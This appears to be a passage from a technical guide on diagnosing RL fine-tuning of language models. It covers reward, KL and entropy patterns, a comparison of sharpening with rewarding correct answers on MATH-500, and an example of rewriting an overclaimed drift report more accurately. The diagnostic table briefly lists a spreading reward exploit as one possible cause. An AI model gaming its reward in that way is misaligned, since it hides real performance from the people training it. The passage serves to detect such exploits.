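| Pattern | Possible causes | Measurement that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward up, KL flat | The policy improved by changing a few decisions; the prompts got easier or the grader changed; the software reset the reference model or loaded the wrong one | Score early and late checkpoints on fixed prompts with one grader, and measure KL from the original weights |
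| KL up, reward flat | Responses got longer; the policy is moving among responses that earn equal rewards; gains on some prompts cancel losses on others | KL per token beside response length, pass rates for each prompt, and a sampler mismatch check |
| Entropy down, reward up | The policy learned the task; it only sharpened its existing preferences; an exploit is spreading | An independent score on harder, unseen problems, control runs without a task reward, and entropy separately for correct and incorrect responses |
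| Reward, KL and entropy all jump | An update was too large; the data, template or length limit changed; an exploit spread suddenly | Score the checkpoints on either side of the jump on fixed prompts, then rerun from the earlier one with the suspected cause removed |

Learning and sharpening can be particularly hard to distinguish early in a run. Mittal and colleagues compared them using the same RL software. One version rewarded correct answers, and the other rewarded responses to which the starting model assigned high probability, which sharpens its output distribution without any information about correctness. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, sharpening reached 63.5 per cent on MATH-500 when stopped early, not far below the 66.8 per cent from rewarding correct answers. By the last checkpoint, sharpening had fallen to 19.6 per cent, while the version that rewarded correct answers had held steady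 at 66.9 per cent.

Response length explains much of that collapse. Every extra token lowers a response's total probability, so pure sharpening favours short responses. When the researchers left the end-of-response token out of the likelihood calculation, the final score was 60.0 per cent. With a stronger 4-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems, rewarding correct answers beat every form of sharpening they tried. A longer run and a harder test can therefore separate the effects of sharpening from those of rewarding correct answers, even when the two look the same at first.

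If all three curves jump, the team should restart from the last good checkpoint both with and without the suspected cause, and repeat each version a few times. A jump that disappears in a single rerun without the suspected cause might have disappeared anyway, because the new run samples different responses.

### Rewriting a claim about drift

Suppose a project report contains this sentence:

> Excessive policy drift during RL damaged the model's instruction following, which fell from 78 to 71 per cent.

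The team tested the model on the same 500 prompts before and after training, sampling one response per prompt at temperature 1 and using the same grader both times. It saved the responses but did not log KL, and it has since deleted the trained weights. The reference model is still available.

The first step is to check whether the policy changed. The 7-point difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 12 points. Since the prompts, grader and settings were the same, the policy probably changed.

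The word "excessive" is much harder to defend. By the previous section's pass-rate formula, a fall from 78 to 71 per cent requires a KL of only about 0.013 nats per response. The team can find an upper limit by scoring the saved responses with the reference model. If the responses average 400 tokens and a surprisal of 0.30 nats per token, the KL is at most 120 nats per response. The true value could lie almost anywhere between these limits.

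Nothing here supports "damaged" as a claim about what drift did, and the saved responses suggest a more specific cause. Suppose 41 of the final responses stop at the length limit, compared with 3 before training. That is 38 more unfinished responses, and the score fell by only 35 correct ones, so truncation could explain the entire drop. A more accurate version would be:

> Instruction following fell from 78 to 71 per cent during RL, measured on the same 500 prompts with the same grader and settings (the 95 per cent interval for the fall is about 2 to 12 points). The team did not log KL, and can infer from the saved responses only that the KL was between about 0.01 and 120 nats per response. The number of truncated responses rose from 3 to 41, which could account for the whole fall, but nobody has tested this.

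If the team had logged a KL of 45 nats, they could report that figure and say that the score fell as KL rose, but not that the rise in KL caused the fall. To find the cause, they would have to train again with a higher length limit, and separately with less drift, and see which change restores the score.
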